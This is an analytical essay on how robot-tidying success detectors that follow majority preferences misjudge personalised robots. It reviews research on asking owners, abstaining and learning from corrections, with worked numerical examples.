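Suppose 60% of people keep bread in the cupboard, 30% on the counter and 10% in the fridge, and each person accepts only one place. These shares are invented but not extreme. In Housekeep, even the robot given the workers' answers put objects where only about 65% of the workers approved.

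A user-blind detector that follows the majority accepts bread in the cupboard and rejects it anywhere else. Two robots put the bread away in 100 homes that match these shares. The cupboard robot always puts it in the cupboard, while the personalised robot puts it where each owner wants it.

| | Satisfied owners | Successes the detector reports | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard robot | 60 | 100 | 40 wrong acceptances |
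| Personalised robot | 100 | 60 | 40 wrong rejections |

The detector ranks the worse robot first. Its verdicts are 60% accurate for both robots, but the errors raise the cupboard robot's score and lower the other's. A developer who tested only the cupboard robot would see a perfect result and have no reason to investigate further.

As the cupboard robot gradually improves, its reported success falls. If it learns to serve ten of the counter owners, it satisfies 70 people, but its reported success drops to 90%. Each further home it gets right lowers that figure by another percentage point.

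Even with partial credit, the detector wrongly ranks the cupboard robot above the personalised robot. If it scores each placement by the share of people who choose it, the cupboard robot averages 0.60 and the personalised robot 0.46 (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). This narrows the gap from 40 points to 14.

The norm works for comparing robots that have no information about the owner. A robot that always used the counter would satisfy 30 people, and the detector would correctly rank it below the cupboard robot. The norm becomes unreliable when a robot has more information about the owner than the detector has.

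The results in *LIBERO-PeRM* would produce a similar reversal, although they concern how a robot handles objects. *LIBERO-PeRM* tested π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, on tasks with a stated preference, such as picking up a mug by its handle. Before any training on preferences, the model completed all of these tasks but scored 25% for satisfying the preference. After training, it completed 78.9% and scored 76.7%. A detector that checked only whether the task was complete would therefore rate the model higher before preference training. This evidence is indirect because such a detector ignores preferences instead of applying the majority's. The two results may also cover slightly different tasks.

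### A limit that better cameras can't raise

A user-blind detector has to treat two homes alike if their images and instructions are the same. Take a scene that a share *a* of owners would accept, and suppose the detector could be in any of their homes. If it accepts the scene, it is right for a share *a* of them. If it rejects the scene, it is right for the other 1 − *a*. It could also accept at random with probability q, but its expected accuracy would then be qa + (1 − q)(1 − a), which lies between those two values. Therefore:

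accuracy on the scene ≤ max(a, 1 − a)

For the bread, the limit is 0.6 when the loaf is in the cupboard, 0.7 on the counter and 0.9 in the fridge. The lowest possible limit is 0.5, when owners are evenly divided.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive the same limit for a program that chooses between two chatbot answers without knowing who will read them. They also show how much a program can gain from knowing the user. In tidying terms, let z be the probability that a particular owner accepts the scene, and let E stand for the average over owners:

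E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

The left side is the highest accuracy a detector can reach if it knows the owner, and the right side is the highest it can reach if it doesn't. If every owner is consistent, z is always 0 or 1 and the left side is 1, so a detector that knows the owner could be right every time. If owners vary from day to day for no visible reason, the left side falls below 1.

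Better perception doesn't remove this limit, because even a perfect record of where the bread is doesn't include where the owner wants it. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the frames of a robot's video together with the simulator's record of where every object was. *Robometer* (2026) introduces a model that compares whole videos of two attempts, and it was 27% more accurate at picking the better attempt than a method that compares only the final frames. Both approaches can catch a dropped loaf that a single photograph would miss.

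Changing the detector's threshold doesn't help either. Suppose a test puts the bread in each of the three places in all 100 homes. That produces 300 scenes, and the owners accept 100 of them.

| Places the detector accepts | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Accuracy | Reported success, cupboard robot | Reported success, personalised robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
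| Cupboard | 40 | 40 | 73% | 100% | 60% |
| Cupboard and counter | 110 | 10 | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| All three | 200 | 0 | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The majority rule's 73% is the average of the three limits, so no user-blind detector can do better on this test. Accepting the counter as well prevents 30 wrong rejections but adds 70 wrong acceptances, because 70 owners don't want their bread there. No threshold ranks the personalised robot first, and at best it ties, when the detector accepts everything or nothing.

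The limit depends on which homes the detector is used in. The personalised robot leaves bread on the counter only when the owner wants it there, so a detector that accepts all three places is always right about that robot. The same detector would approve all 40 of the cupboard robot's mistakes, so a developer can safely use it only if they already know that the robot puts things where each owner wants them.

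### The same people every time

Some detector errors are random, and repetition removes most of them. Suppose glare makes a detector wrong about one photograph in ten. If it takes five independent photographs and uses the majority result, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

An error about preferences doesn't shrink in this way. If an owner wants bread kept on the counter, the majority detector will be wrong about it every day of the month. A second detector that has learned the same norm will give the same wrong verdict, which makes that verdict look more certain. An overall accuracy of 60% therefore means that the detector is always right for 60 out of 100 owners and always wrong for the other 40.

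Barreto and colleagues describe the same problem for a question on which users split 51 to 49. A system that always gives the more popular answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. If it varies its answers in proportion to their popularity, everybody is unhappy about half the time. This spreads the errors more fairly, but a robot that did it would keep changing where it puts each person's bread.

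For some people, an unusual placement is a practical necessity. Someone who uses a wheelchair may keep plates on the counter because the cupboard is too high. Someone with poor eyesight may keep the kettle, mugs and tea in a fixed row to find them by touch. In these homes, a robot that follows the majority can put things where their owner can't reach or find them. The errors also affect many objects at once, because someone who can't reach the upper cupboards needs another place for everything that most people store there.

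Recruiting more annotators doesn't help a small group. Suppose 5% of people can't reach an upper cupboard, and ten randomly chosen annotators vote on where plates belong. The chance that none of the ten belongs to this group is 60%, and the chance that six or more do is only about three in a million. With a thousand annotators, some would almost certainly belong to the group, but they would be even less likely to form a majority.

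Annotators aren't a random sample. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which examines majority votes on subjective questions about text, points out that crowd workers tend to be young and that older adults can hold different views about ageing. The paper isn't evidence about storage, but its argument should apply there too if age or health changes what people can comfortably reach.

Cultural differences raise a similar problem. A habit that is rare in the country where researchers recruit their annotators may be normal in the country where a company sells the robot. Wu and colleagues name cultural background as one reason that placements vary, but they don't measure its effect.

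### When the bread was already in the right place

Marta keeps her bread on the counter. One evening she asks her robot to tidy the kitchen and then set the table for breakfast. The loaf is where she wants it, but the detector classifies it as out of place, so the robot moves it to the cupboard. The detector accepts the new position, and the robot sets the table and reports that both jobs succeeded. The next morning Marta puts the loaf back on the counter. The detector classifies it as new mess, and in the evening the robot moves it again.

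Retrying can even turn a correct action into a mistake. If the robot puts a new loaf on Marta's counter, the detector rejects it. The detector rejects it again if the robot puts the loaf down more carefully in the same place, and lets the robot continue only when it tries the cupboard. If the cupboard is full, the robot may keep trying and never set the table.

The robot's log now wrongly marks bread on Marta's counter as a failure and bread in her cupboard as a success. If a developer keeps only the recordings marked as successes for training, such errors will affect other homes too. The personalised robot's 100 recordings show 60 loaves in cupboards, 30 on counters and 10 in fridges. Filtering leaves only the 60 cupboard recordings, so a new robot trained on them will have no examples of homes where bread belongs anywhere else.

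Using the verdicts as rewards has a similar effect. In Marta's home, the robot gets a reward of 1 for the cupboard and 0 for the counter. Even if the developer gives the robot a note of her preference, following the note lowers its reward, so the robot learns to ignore it.

Correct labels from real owners wouldn't solve this if the developer discarded the owners' identities. A detector trained on their pooled verdicts could learn only that 60% accept the cupboard, 30% the counter and 10% the fridge. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an equivalent example for chatbots. If one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, a shared reward model scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user.

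A model may lose minority views even if it keeps track of who gave each label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares three models that classify hateful and offensive posts. On posts that annotators disagreed about, roughly 70% of the models' predictions matched the majority and 30% matched any annotator in the minority. One model had a separate output for each annotator, but its final answer was the average of those outputs, which can hide minority views even when the separate outputs reflect them.

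Training a language model with a reward model that has no information about the user doesn't always make its answers worse for individual users. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with each of six such reward models. A larger model then scored its answers against individual users' criteria. The average score was 0.136 before training. Two of the reward models lowered it, to 0.093 and 0.077, and two others raised it to about 0.33.

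The improvements are plausible because a clear, useful answer meets many people's personal criteria as well as general ones. That overlap is missing in the case of Marta's bread, because the cupboard is wrong for her. The two falls may have another cause, since the researchers turned off the usual penalty for drifting far from the original model. Without that penalty, a model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

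### Five objects at once

Some tests count a room as a success only if every object is in the right place. Suppose the room contains five objects, each with the same 60/30/10 split, and that people's preferences for one object are independent of their preferences for the others. The share of owners who want all five in the most popular places is:

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

The cupboard robot now gets a perfect report in every home, although only 8% of owners accept the whole room. The personalised robot satisfies every owner but gets a perfect report in only 8% of homes. The gap between their reported scores has grown from 40 points to 92.

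Preferences in real homes are unlikely to be fully independent. If the same 60% of owners chose the most popular place for all five objects, the share who accept the whole room would be 60%. If every owner had at least one unusual preference, it would be zero. Stronger agreement about each object raises the share, but even with 90% agreement on each of the five, only 59% of owners would accept the whole room if their preferences were independent.

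The majority rule also fails for whole rooms. In the independent case, the most popular arrangement suits 8% of owners. If the test pairs arrangements with owners at random, the most accurate user-blind detector rejects every room. It would be right at least 92% of the time but useless for deciding whether a robot had tidied well. Kant and colleagues avoid this problem in Housekeep by taking a majority on each object separately.

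### Tests of judges that know the user

A direct test would show a vision-language model photographs of tidied rooms and ask whether each owner would be satisfied, with and without the owner's preferences in the prompt. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for tidying. The closest results are indirect because they come from planners, which choose where objects go instead of judging where they are. For example, TidyBot's language model placed only 45.6% of objects correctly without the user's examples.

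A detector could use the same information that planners use, such as the user's earlier arrangements and the objects already in place. The planner in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* can also mark an object as one the user wouldn't place. A detector would need a similar option, or it would count every object left out on purpose as a failure.

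The closest test of vision-language models concerns how robots should behave around people. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) showed ten participants 1,800 scenes, each with five reasonable things a robot could do, and asked which they preferred. Participants could choose more than one and picked 2.24 on average. The researchers tested how well 18 models predicted each person's choices, with and without a profile based on a questionnaire about personality, trust in robots and other traits. All 18 did better with a profile, by 2.25 to 16.81 points out of 100.

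These gains are probably overstated. For each participant and model, the researchers report whichever version of the profile worked best, and picking the best of several results raises a score even if the profile is useless.

The scoring also rewards models for choosing more actions. Half of the score depends on whether at least one chosen action matches the participant's, and the other half measures how much the two sets overlap. For a participant who chose two actions, a program that chose all five would score 79, while the best model in the study averaged 74.8. In the example that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, adding a profile changed a model's answer from one action to three. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing more actions.

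Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, provide stronger evidence that a rater's identity matters. In the data they used, 444 people had rated how appropriate it would be for a robot to vacuum, carry food or do other jobs in simulated living rooms. Predictions from five kinds of model given only the scene correlated with individual ratings at 0.28 to 0.31. Adding collaborative filtering, which used each person's other ratings, raised the correlations to between 0.53 and 0.57.

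The scene-only models had different designs but very similar results, as expected if they lacked information about the rater. But the method also learns how generous each person's ratings generally are. A detector with data showing that an owner is easy to please would make better predictions, even with no data on where that owner keeps things. In a second dataset, about robots moving near people, scene-only models already reached correlations of 0.90 to 0.92, so information about the rater could add little.

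The clearest comparison comes from a text benchmark by Ma and colleagues, in which a judge chooses between two answers to a user's question, one written to meet that user's personal criteria and one written to avoid them. Without user information, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. With the user's criteria, it was right 98–99% of the time.

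Neither figure transfers directly to tidying. The judge without user information had some help, because human annotators rated the answers that met the criteria as more helpful in general. The judge with the criteria may have had help too, since Gemini 3 Flash also wrote both answers. Each question belonged to only one user, so the judge never had to give opposite verdicts on the same answers for different users, as a judge of tidying must for bread on the counter.

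When Ma and colleagues added the user's earlier posts to the prompt, general-purpose judges became less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when another model first turned those posts into criteria. A tidying detector might likewise do better with the sentence "bread goes on the counter" than with a folder of old kitchen photographs.

A detector may not need much information to judge by one person's preferences instead of the average household's. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that, with fewer than ten choices from a new user, a personalised reward model predicted which chatbot answers that user would prefer 10–15% better than a shared model, by a standard measure of ranking accuracy. The personalised model drew on patterns from other users. A separate model for each person performed poorly because it had too few choices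 to learn from.

### How much of the disagreement matters?

A defender of the population norm could accept this arithmetic and still argue that real homes aren't like the bread example. They could give three reasons, each partly right: some people who seem to disagree have answered carelessly, most objects have an obvious place, and owners don't mind every departure from their favourite arrangement.

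Suppose some respondents in the bread survey chose one of the three places at random. They can make up at most 30% of the sample, because a third of them would choose the fridge and only 10% of all respondents did. At that limit, 71% of the remaining respondents chose the cupboard and 29% chose the counter. Excluding random answers could therefore reduce the disagreement from 40% to no less than 29%.

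The results of Ozbey and colleagues are also evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, since a person's earlier ratings can't help predict random answers. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes how researchers can reduce the effect of noise by comparing a classifier with each annotator's stable opinion instead of the majority label.

A program can also filter out careless answers without removing the minority's. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes one that tries to separate carelessness from consistent disagreement between groups. In simulations, it recovered most of the true labels for both the majority and a minority that had a quarter as much data. Other methods did worse for the minority as the groups' views moved apart.

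Agreement about obvious places reduces the problem more. If 98% of people keep milk in the fridge, a user-blind detector can be right about milk for 98% of owners. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that when annotators mostly agreed, every way of combining their judgements ranked AI systems similarly. Barreto and colleagues add that a shared model can be better when people agree, because it needs fewer examples.

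Suppose a kitchen has 15 objects with 98% agreement and five that split like the bread. If a robot puts every object in its most popular place, the majority detector judges 88.5% of the objects correctly on average. It makes 2.3 wrong verdicts per home, and two of them are about the five disputed objects. The overall accuracy figure doesn't show that the detector is wrong about 40% of those five.

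The cupboard robot benefits most when people accept more than one place. If half of the counter and fridge owners would also accept the cupboard, it satisfies 80% of people instead of 60%. The personalised robot already satisfies everyone, so it gains nothing, and the detector still reports 60% success for it. Its reported success rises only if people also accept the less popular places and the survey covers every place they would accept. For instance, if half of the cupboard owners would also accept the counter, the counter gains majority support and the personalised robot's reported success rises to 90%, still below the cupboard robot's 100%.

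Raters in PARSEC often called more than one arrangement perfect, which is some evidence of such tolerance, but they were strangers judging on the owner's behalf. Tolerance also probably depends on the reason for a preference. Someone who keeps bread on the counter out of habit may not mind finding it in the cupboard, but someone who keeps it there because they can't reach the cupboard will mind.

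All three points could hold at once. If careless answers explain as much of the disagreement as they can, and half of the remaining counter owners accept the cupboard, then for each of the five disputed objects, about 86% of owners are satisfied. The detector's average accuracy in the 20-object kitchen rises to 95%, or about one wrong verdict per home. If errors were independent across objects, about a third of owners would accept the whole room. But the errors wouldn't be spread evenly. Many owners with conventional habits would see none, while someone who can't reach the upper cupboards could see several every day.

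## When should a robot follow the average, ask, or leave an object alone?

A robot that isn't sure where an owner wants an object can put it in the most popular place, ask the owner, or leave it where it is. The best choice depends on how likely the robot is to be wrong, how much a mistake matters, and how much a question annoys the owner.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the robot's best guess is right, L the cost of a misplacement and q the cost of a question. The robot should ask when the expected cost of acting is higher than the cost of asking:

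(1 − p) × L > q

Suppose a misplaced object causes the owner 10 units of annoyance and a question causes 2. If the robot is 60% confident, acting causes 0.4 × 10 = 4 units on average, so it should ask. At 90% confidence, acting causes 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit on average, so it should go ahead. The break-even point is 80%. A robot that knows only that 60% of people keep bread in the cupboard should therefore ask a new owner.

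Leaving the object alone can also have the lowest average penalty. Suppose the loaf is on the counter, where 30% of owners want it, and the penalty for leaving it in the wrong place is only 3, because the owner at least knows where it is. The average penalty for leaving it is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which is about half the penalty for moving it to the cupboard and slightly more than the penalty for asking. If the owner is asleep and the penalty for asking rises to 6, the robot should leave the loaf alone.

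The robot can use an answer more than once. At 90% confidence, asking adds a larger penalty than it avoids on average in a single evening. But if the robot would otherwise repeat the same mistake for three evenings, the average penalty for acting without asking is 3, which is more than the penalty for asking. The robot therefore has more reason to ask about a mug it handles every day than about Christmas lights.

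The rule works only if the robot's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that guesses it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, the average penalty for acting is 3, and the robot should have asked.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tests a rule of this kind for deciding whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one and 0 for asking about an ambiguous one. If an instruction can only be clear or ambiguous, and p is the probability that it is clear, the robot should act when 5(1 − p) < p, which means when p is above 5/6. On household instructions, the average penalty per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three alternatives. One alternative listed the penalties in the language model's prompt, and this worked less well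 than using them to calculate the decision.

The source of the confidence figure also mattered. Derner asked each language model the same question ten times and counted the answers as votes, but the votes were often unanimous, which made every decision look equally certain. For two of the six model set-ups, a rule based on votes alone never carried out a clear instruction. Derner's full method avoids this by combining the votes with graded scores for ambiguity and risk. The tests covered written decisions about instructions, so they support the arithmetic but don't show how well a robot can estimate its confidence about where someone wants an object to go.

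### PerSim personalises only some objects

The simplest way to limit questions is to use the average for objects that nearly everyone treats alike. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, introduce PerSim, which helps a robot decide which room to search for a lost object. It combines the rooms where people in general keep the object with a prediction based on the resident's personality:

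P(room) = α × P_traits(room) + (1 − α) × P_population(room)

α = (4.3 − ρ) / (4.3 − 3.8), limited to between 0 and 1

Here ρ is the object's *rigidity*, an average rating from 1 (its location is random) to 5 (fixed). PerSim uses only the population estimate at 4.3 or above, only the personality estimate at 3.8 or below, and a mixture of the two in between. Suppose mugs have a rigidity of 4.2, which makes α, the weight on the personality estimate, 0.2. If the population estimate gives the kitchen a probability of 0.7 and the personality estimate gives it 0.4, the mixture gives it 0.64.

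The human data come from 200 adults recruited online. They filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, then reported, for each of 15 objects, which rooms they keep it in, what is usually nearby and how fixed its location is. Li and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on these answers and had it generate 14 days of object movements for 16 combinations of personality traits in five simulated homes. After automatic checks, the researchers had 27,976 movements, which they used to train and test a separate predictor.

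| Objects | Correct first room, population estimate | Correct first room, personality estimate | Reduction in search cost with PerSim's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, such as toothbrushes and pillows | 78.4% | 78.0% | 3.7% |
| Moderate, such as mugs and keys | 52.1% | 54.3% | 6.4% |
| Variable: phones, water bottles and notebooks | 47.8% | 61.0% | 12.0% |

Search effort combines the number of rooms visited with the number of wasted checks inside the right room. Over all objects, the mixture reduced it by 7.8% compared with the population estimate. Using the personality estimate for every object reduced it by 7.3%, so the mixing rule added only half a percentage point.

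These results show that the predictor can recover a link between personality and placement that the generator put into the data, but they are weaker evidence about real homes. The same 200 people also compared the two estimates without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the personality estimate 28.4% of the time for fixed objects and 36.3% for variable ones (phones, water bottles and notebooks). The increase supports the idea that personalisation helps more when an object moves around. But people still preferred the population estimate nearly two-thirds of the time for variable objects, where PerSim ignores it.

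PerSim was also built to find objects, not to judge tidiness, so it predicts habits that may not be preferences, such as leaving a phone in the bathroom. Rigidity is the wrong test for tidying because it measures whether each person keeps an object in one place, not whether different people choose the same place. Suppose each person always keeps bread in one spot, but 60% choose the cupboard, 30% the counter and 10% the fridge. Bread would get the highest possible rigidity, so a robot using PerSim's rule would follow the average and put it in the wrong place in 40% of homes. A tidying robot should instead personalise where it puts objects that different owners want in different places.

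### APRICOT asks where its guesses disagree

A robot can find out where someone wants the milk more directly by watching and asking than by using a personality questionnaire. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that watches the owner put groceries into a fridge twice and then asks yes-or-no questions about whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

APRICOT first has a language model write five possible preferences that fit both demonstrations, and treats them as equally likely. For each one, it plans where to put the new groceries. It then generates two questions for every pair of preferences, 20 in all, and chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty most:

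information gain = H(before) − average H(after)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that equals log₂ n bits for n equally likely possibilities. Suppose the five preferences are equally likely, and three put strawberries on the top shelf while two put them in the drawer. Asking about the strawberries reduces the entropy by an average of 0.97 bits, from 2.32 to 1.35. A question that separates one preference from the other four reduces it by an average of only 0.72 bits. After each answer, APRICOT raises the probability of the preferences that fit it and lowers that of the others.

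To decide when to stop asking questions, APRICOT calculates how much worse each plan is than the best available one under each remaining preference, then averages these differences, weighted by probability. It stops when some plan's average is 0.07 or less. Suppose a plan for six objects suits four of five equally likely preferences but misplaces two objects under the fifth. The average is 1/5 × 2/6 = 0.067, so APRICOT stops. With the costs used above, another question would still be worthwhile, because the plan has a 20% chance of two misplacements, for an average cost of 4.

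The objects also have to fit in the fridge. The language model chooses a shelf for each object, and a program searches for positions where nothing collides. If an object doesn't fit, the model revises the plan, up to four times. In one test, a pineapple and a red pepper couldn't both fit on the left of the bottom shelf, so the revised plan put the pepper on the right of the top shelf, which the preference also allowed.

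Wang and colleagues tested the question-asking part of APRICOT on 100 computer-generated cases. It found a preference equivalent to the correct one in 58% of cases and asked 2.15 questions on average. A method that asked no questions succeeded in 35% of cases. Two methods that let a language model run the conversation succeeded in 39% and 43%, and asked about 7.7 and 4 questions respectively. Choosing questions by information gain therefore produced better results with less work for the user.

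The user was also a language model, and its wrong answers accounted for nine of the 42 failures. A real owner might do better. In another 11 failures, none of the five preferences was right, so no answer could have led to the correct one. For the more complicated preferences, asking more questions lowered accuracy, because each question was another chance for error.

In real-robot tests of the three fridge scenarios with the least space, the planner found a collision-free position for 96% of objects. For 89%, it satisfied the preference that APRICOT had inferred, though that preference was sometimes wrong. The paper's list of nine scenarios shows six correct preferences, although its overall figure of 0.56 implies five. In two of the three listed failures, APRICOT had asked no questions. Its stopping rule checks whether a plan suits the candidate preferences, so it can't detect a mistake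 they all share.

### APOLLO can leave an object unplaced

APRICOT finds a place for every object it receives. APOLLO, the method introduced in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, treats "unplaced" as another possible destination. This allows *abstention*, in which a robot leaves an object unplaced.

APOLLO's main part is a small model trained only on one user's earlier arrangements of one environment. It learns a list of numbers for each object and each surface, and adjusts the surface's numbers for the objects already there and in the rest of the scene. The better an object's numbers match a surface's, the higher the probability of that placement. APOLLO then compares the two most likely options:

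margin = p₁ − p₂

If the margin is large enough, APOLLO uses the small model's choice. Otherwise it queries a language model with the prompts from ContextSortLM, the method that keeps several valid places for an object. On PARSEC, the benchmark of arrangements by real people, the required margin was 0.15. If the two best shelves have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, the margin is 0.20 and APOLLO uses the small model's choice. If they have 0.42 and 0.38, the margin is 0.04 and it queries the language model.

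The margin can be large even when confidence is low. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, APOLLO acts despite a 60% chance of being wrong. A language model may interpret the earlier arrangements better, but unlike the owner, it can't supply a fact that they don't contain.

APOLLO's placement accuracy on PARSEC was 0.61, compared with 0.59 for both the small model alone and ContextSortLM. It sent 23% of objects to the language model and took about a quarter as long as ContextSortLM. The speedup is clearer than the accuracy gain. The researchers chose the margin by trying different values on saved predictions, and if those predictions came from the test itself, picking the best value could account for part of the two-point gain.

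PARSEC has no objects that should stay unplaced, so the researchers built another benchmark, APOR. The language model Gemma-27B simulated 30 users arranging objects in 150 rooms. The users followed ten organising styles, such as keeping everything within easy reach or displaying as much as possible. No human checked whether these preferences were realistic. The researchers also discarded 60% of the objects that Gemma-27B left unplaced, so APOR doesn't show how often real owners would want something left alone.

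| Method | All objects | Objects with a correct surface | Objects that should stay unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Small model alone | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| ContextSortLM | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

APOLLO scored higher than ContextSortLM overall, 0.39 to 0.25, entirely because it left more objects alone. When an object had a correct surface, ContextSortLM found it more often. Averaged over the ten styles, about 30% of the objects the robot had to decide about should have been left unplaced. A program that never placed anything would therefore score roughly 0.30, higher than ContextSortLM and not far below APOLLO.

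For users who needed everything within reach, APOLLO scored 0.29, only slightly above the roughly 0.25 it would have scored by leaving everything alone. Following a population norm works badly for users like these.

APOR still shows that choosing a shelf and recognising that an object needs no shelf are separate skills. A robot could also leave an object alone because it is unsure, but APOLLO has no rule for this. It leaves an object unplaced only when that is the model's best guess about what the user wants.

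### A detector that can answer "unknown"

A success detector can use the same penalty rule. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong verdict and 2 for a question, and the detector's only data is how many people keep bread in each place.

| Where the bread is | Best verdict without asking | Chance of being right | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | Success | 60% | 4 | Ask |
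| Counter | Failure | 70% | 3 | Ask |
| Fridge | Failure | 90% | 1 | Report failure |

This fixes the reversed ranking of the two robots in the 100 homes, so the personalised robot now scores higher. The detector asks 100 owners about the cupboard robot and records 60 successes, while for the personalised robot it asks the 90 owners whose bread is in the cupboard or on the counter and records 90 successes.

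The ten remaining errors all affect owners who want their bread in the fridge. The detector never triggers a question for them because so few people share their preference. A rule based on the population's confidence therefore triggers the fewest questions where a preference is rarest. To address this, the robot could ask each owner once where bread belongs, regardless of the detector's output, or treat an owner who has already given several unusual answers as less predictable than average.

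If nobody is available to answer, the detector can report "unknown". The robot should then leave the object alone and go on to the next task, and the developer should leave the verdict out of the training data. Reporting "unknown" is different from reporting failure. *MALLVI* (2026), a robot control system, has its checking model mark a task as incomplete when unsure. That is sensible if a gripper may have missed a cup, but in a home where bread belongs on the counter, the same rule might lead a robot to move a loaf that was already in the right place.

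Some checking models, such as the one in *VLA^2* (2025), must answer yes or no. *ProactiveVLA* (2026) also allows "uncertain" when something blocks the view or the images don't establish the outcome. A tidying detector needs to be able to answer "uncertain" even for a clear photograph of a loaf if the owner's preference is unknown.

The detector in *RoboJev* gives a calibrated probability that the robot completed its instruction, but that isn't enough for tidying because it doesn't account for who the user is. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) comes closer to what tidying needs. It calibrates a model that checks a robot's possible actions. The robot can then ask the user for clarification when a request is ambiguous, such as when it doesn't know where the bread goes, or ask for more training when it lacks a skill, such as when it keeps dropping the bread.

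### When the owner moves something back

When an owner moves the bread from the cupboard back to the counter, the robot gets evidence of where the owner wants it without having to ask. The detector can then change the recorded success to a failure, so that later training doesn't repeat the mistake. The move is weaker evidence if people often move bread for other reasons.

Suppose an owner who wants bread on the counter would move it there 80% of the time, while an owner who wants it elsewhere would leave it there 10% of the time, perhaps after making a sandwich. These two figures are invented. Before the move, the chance that this owner prefers the counter is 30%. After it, the chance is:

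(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

This is just below the 80% needed to act without asking. If the owner moves the loaf again the next day, for independent reasons, the chance rises to about 96%, and the robot can leave bread on the counter from then on. But someone who makes a sandwich every day and never puts the bread away would produce the same two observations. The moves wouldn't be independent, and the robot would be learning a habit, even though the owner might prefer it to put the bread away.

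A correction also may not show what the owner wants most. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats a person's correction of a robot's movement as better than what the robot had planned, but not necessarily as the person's ideal. Someone who moves bread out of the cupboard may put it on the counter only because the bread bin is full. The robot can be fairly sure that this person doesn't want the bread in the cupboard, but less sure that they want it on the counter.

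It may also be unclear which feature of the new place matters. In *Pack It My Way* (2026), a resident corrects the position of one object, and the robot stores that position relative to two others. If those two later move, the robot applies the same relation to their new positions. This works if the owner wants the bread beside the toaster, but not if the owner wants it on the low counter and the toaster has moved to a high shelf. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) reduce such ambiguity by keeping the robot's movement the same while a person edits the scene, so that only the moved object can explain the edit, but a robot that returns to a changed kitchen can't control what else happened there.

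A lack of correction is even weaker evidence. The owner may be satisfied, may not have noticed, or may be unable to reach the cupboard where the robot put the bread. A robot that counts every uncorrected placement as a success will overestimate how well it serves people who struggle to correct it.

### How much do questions bother people?

The cost of 2 for a question is an assumption, and the real cost will vary with the owner and the moment. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that raises the cost sharply after each question and then lets it fall steadily to a minimum. The robot asks only when its uncertainty exceeds the current cost. Some methods in *PACT* (2026) use a daily limit on questions instead. A limit keeps the robot from asking too much, but the robot also has to save some questions for later in the day.

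In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how people experienced such questions. In a laboratory arranged like a home, 18 participants wore smart glasses and put away three sets of five objects. In one round, they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In two others, the robot asked them up to three questions per object, either while they worked or afterwards. Participants rated each burden from 1 to 7.

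| Burden | User decides what to say | Questions afterwards | Questions during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Need to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Questions during tidying seemed to interrupt people more than questions afterwards, but the evidence is weak. The direct comparison gave p = 0.046, and the test across all three conditions wasn't statistically significant. Eleven participants liked questions during tidying best, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to decide for themselves. The interruptions therefore seem to have been tolerable, and many participants valued being able to answer with the object in their hand.

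The participants were aged 19 to 33, most of them undergraduates, and each spent about an hour in the laboratory. Someone who gets 15 questions every evening might feel differently by the second week. The ratings can't be converted into the decision rule's penalty for asking a question, because Hu and colleagues didn't ask how many questions people would accept to avoid one misplaced object. They also didn't test whether the answers helped a robot put things away.

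In interviews, one participant wanted to pause the questions when busy. Another wanted the robot to ask immediately only about objects whose place varies, and to leave questions about objects with a fixed place for later. A third complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered. If the robot repeated the stored preference, such as "bread goes on the counter", the owner could correct a misunderstanding before the robot acted on it.

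In the interviews, a participant also asked for information to stay on local devices instead of going to a company's database, but this doesn't show how common such privacy concerns are. The glasses sent video of everything in front of the wearer to the study's server, which is much more than a robot needs to learn where bread goes.

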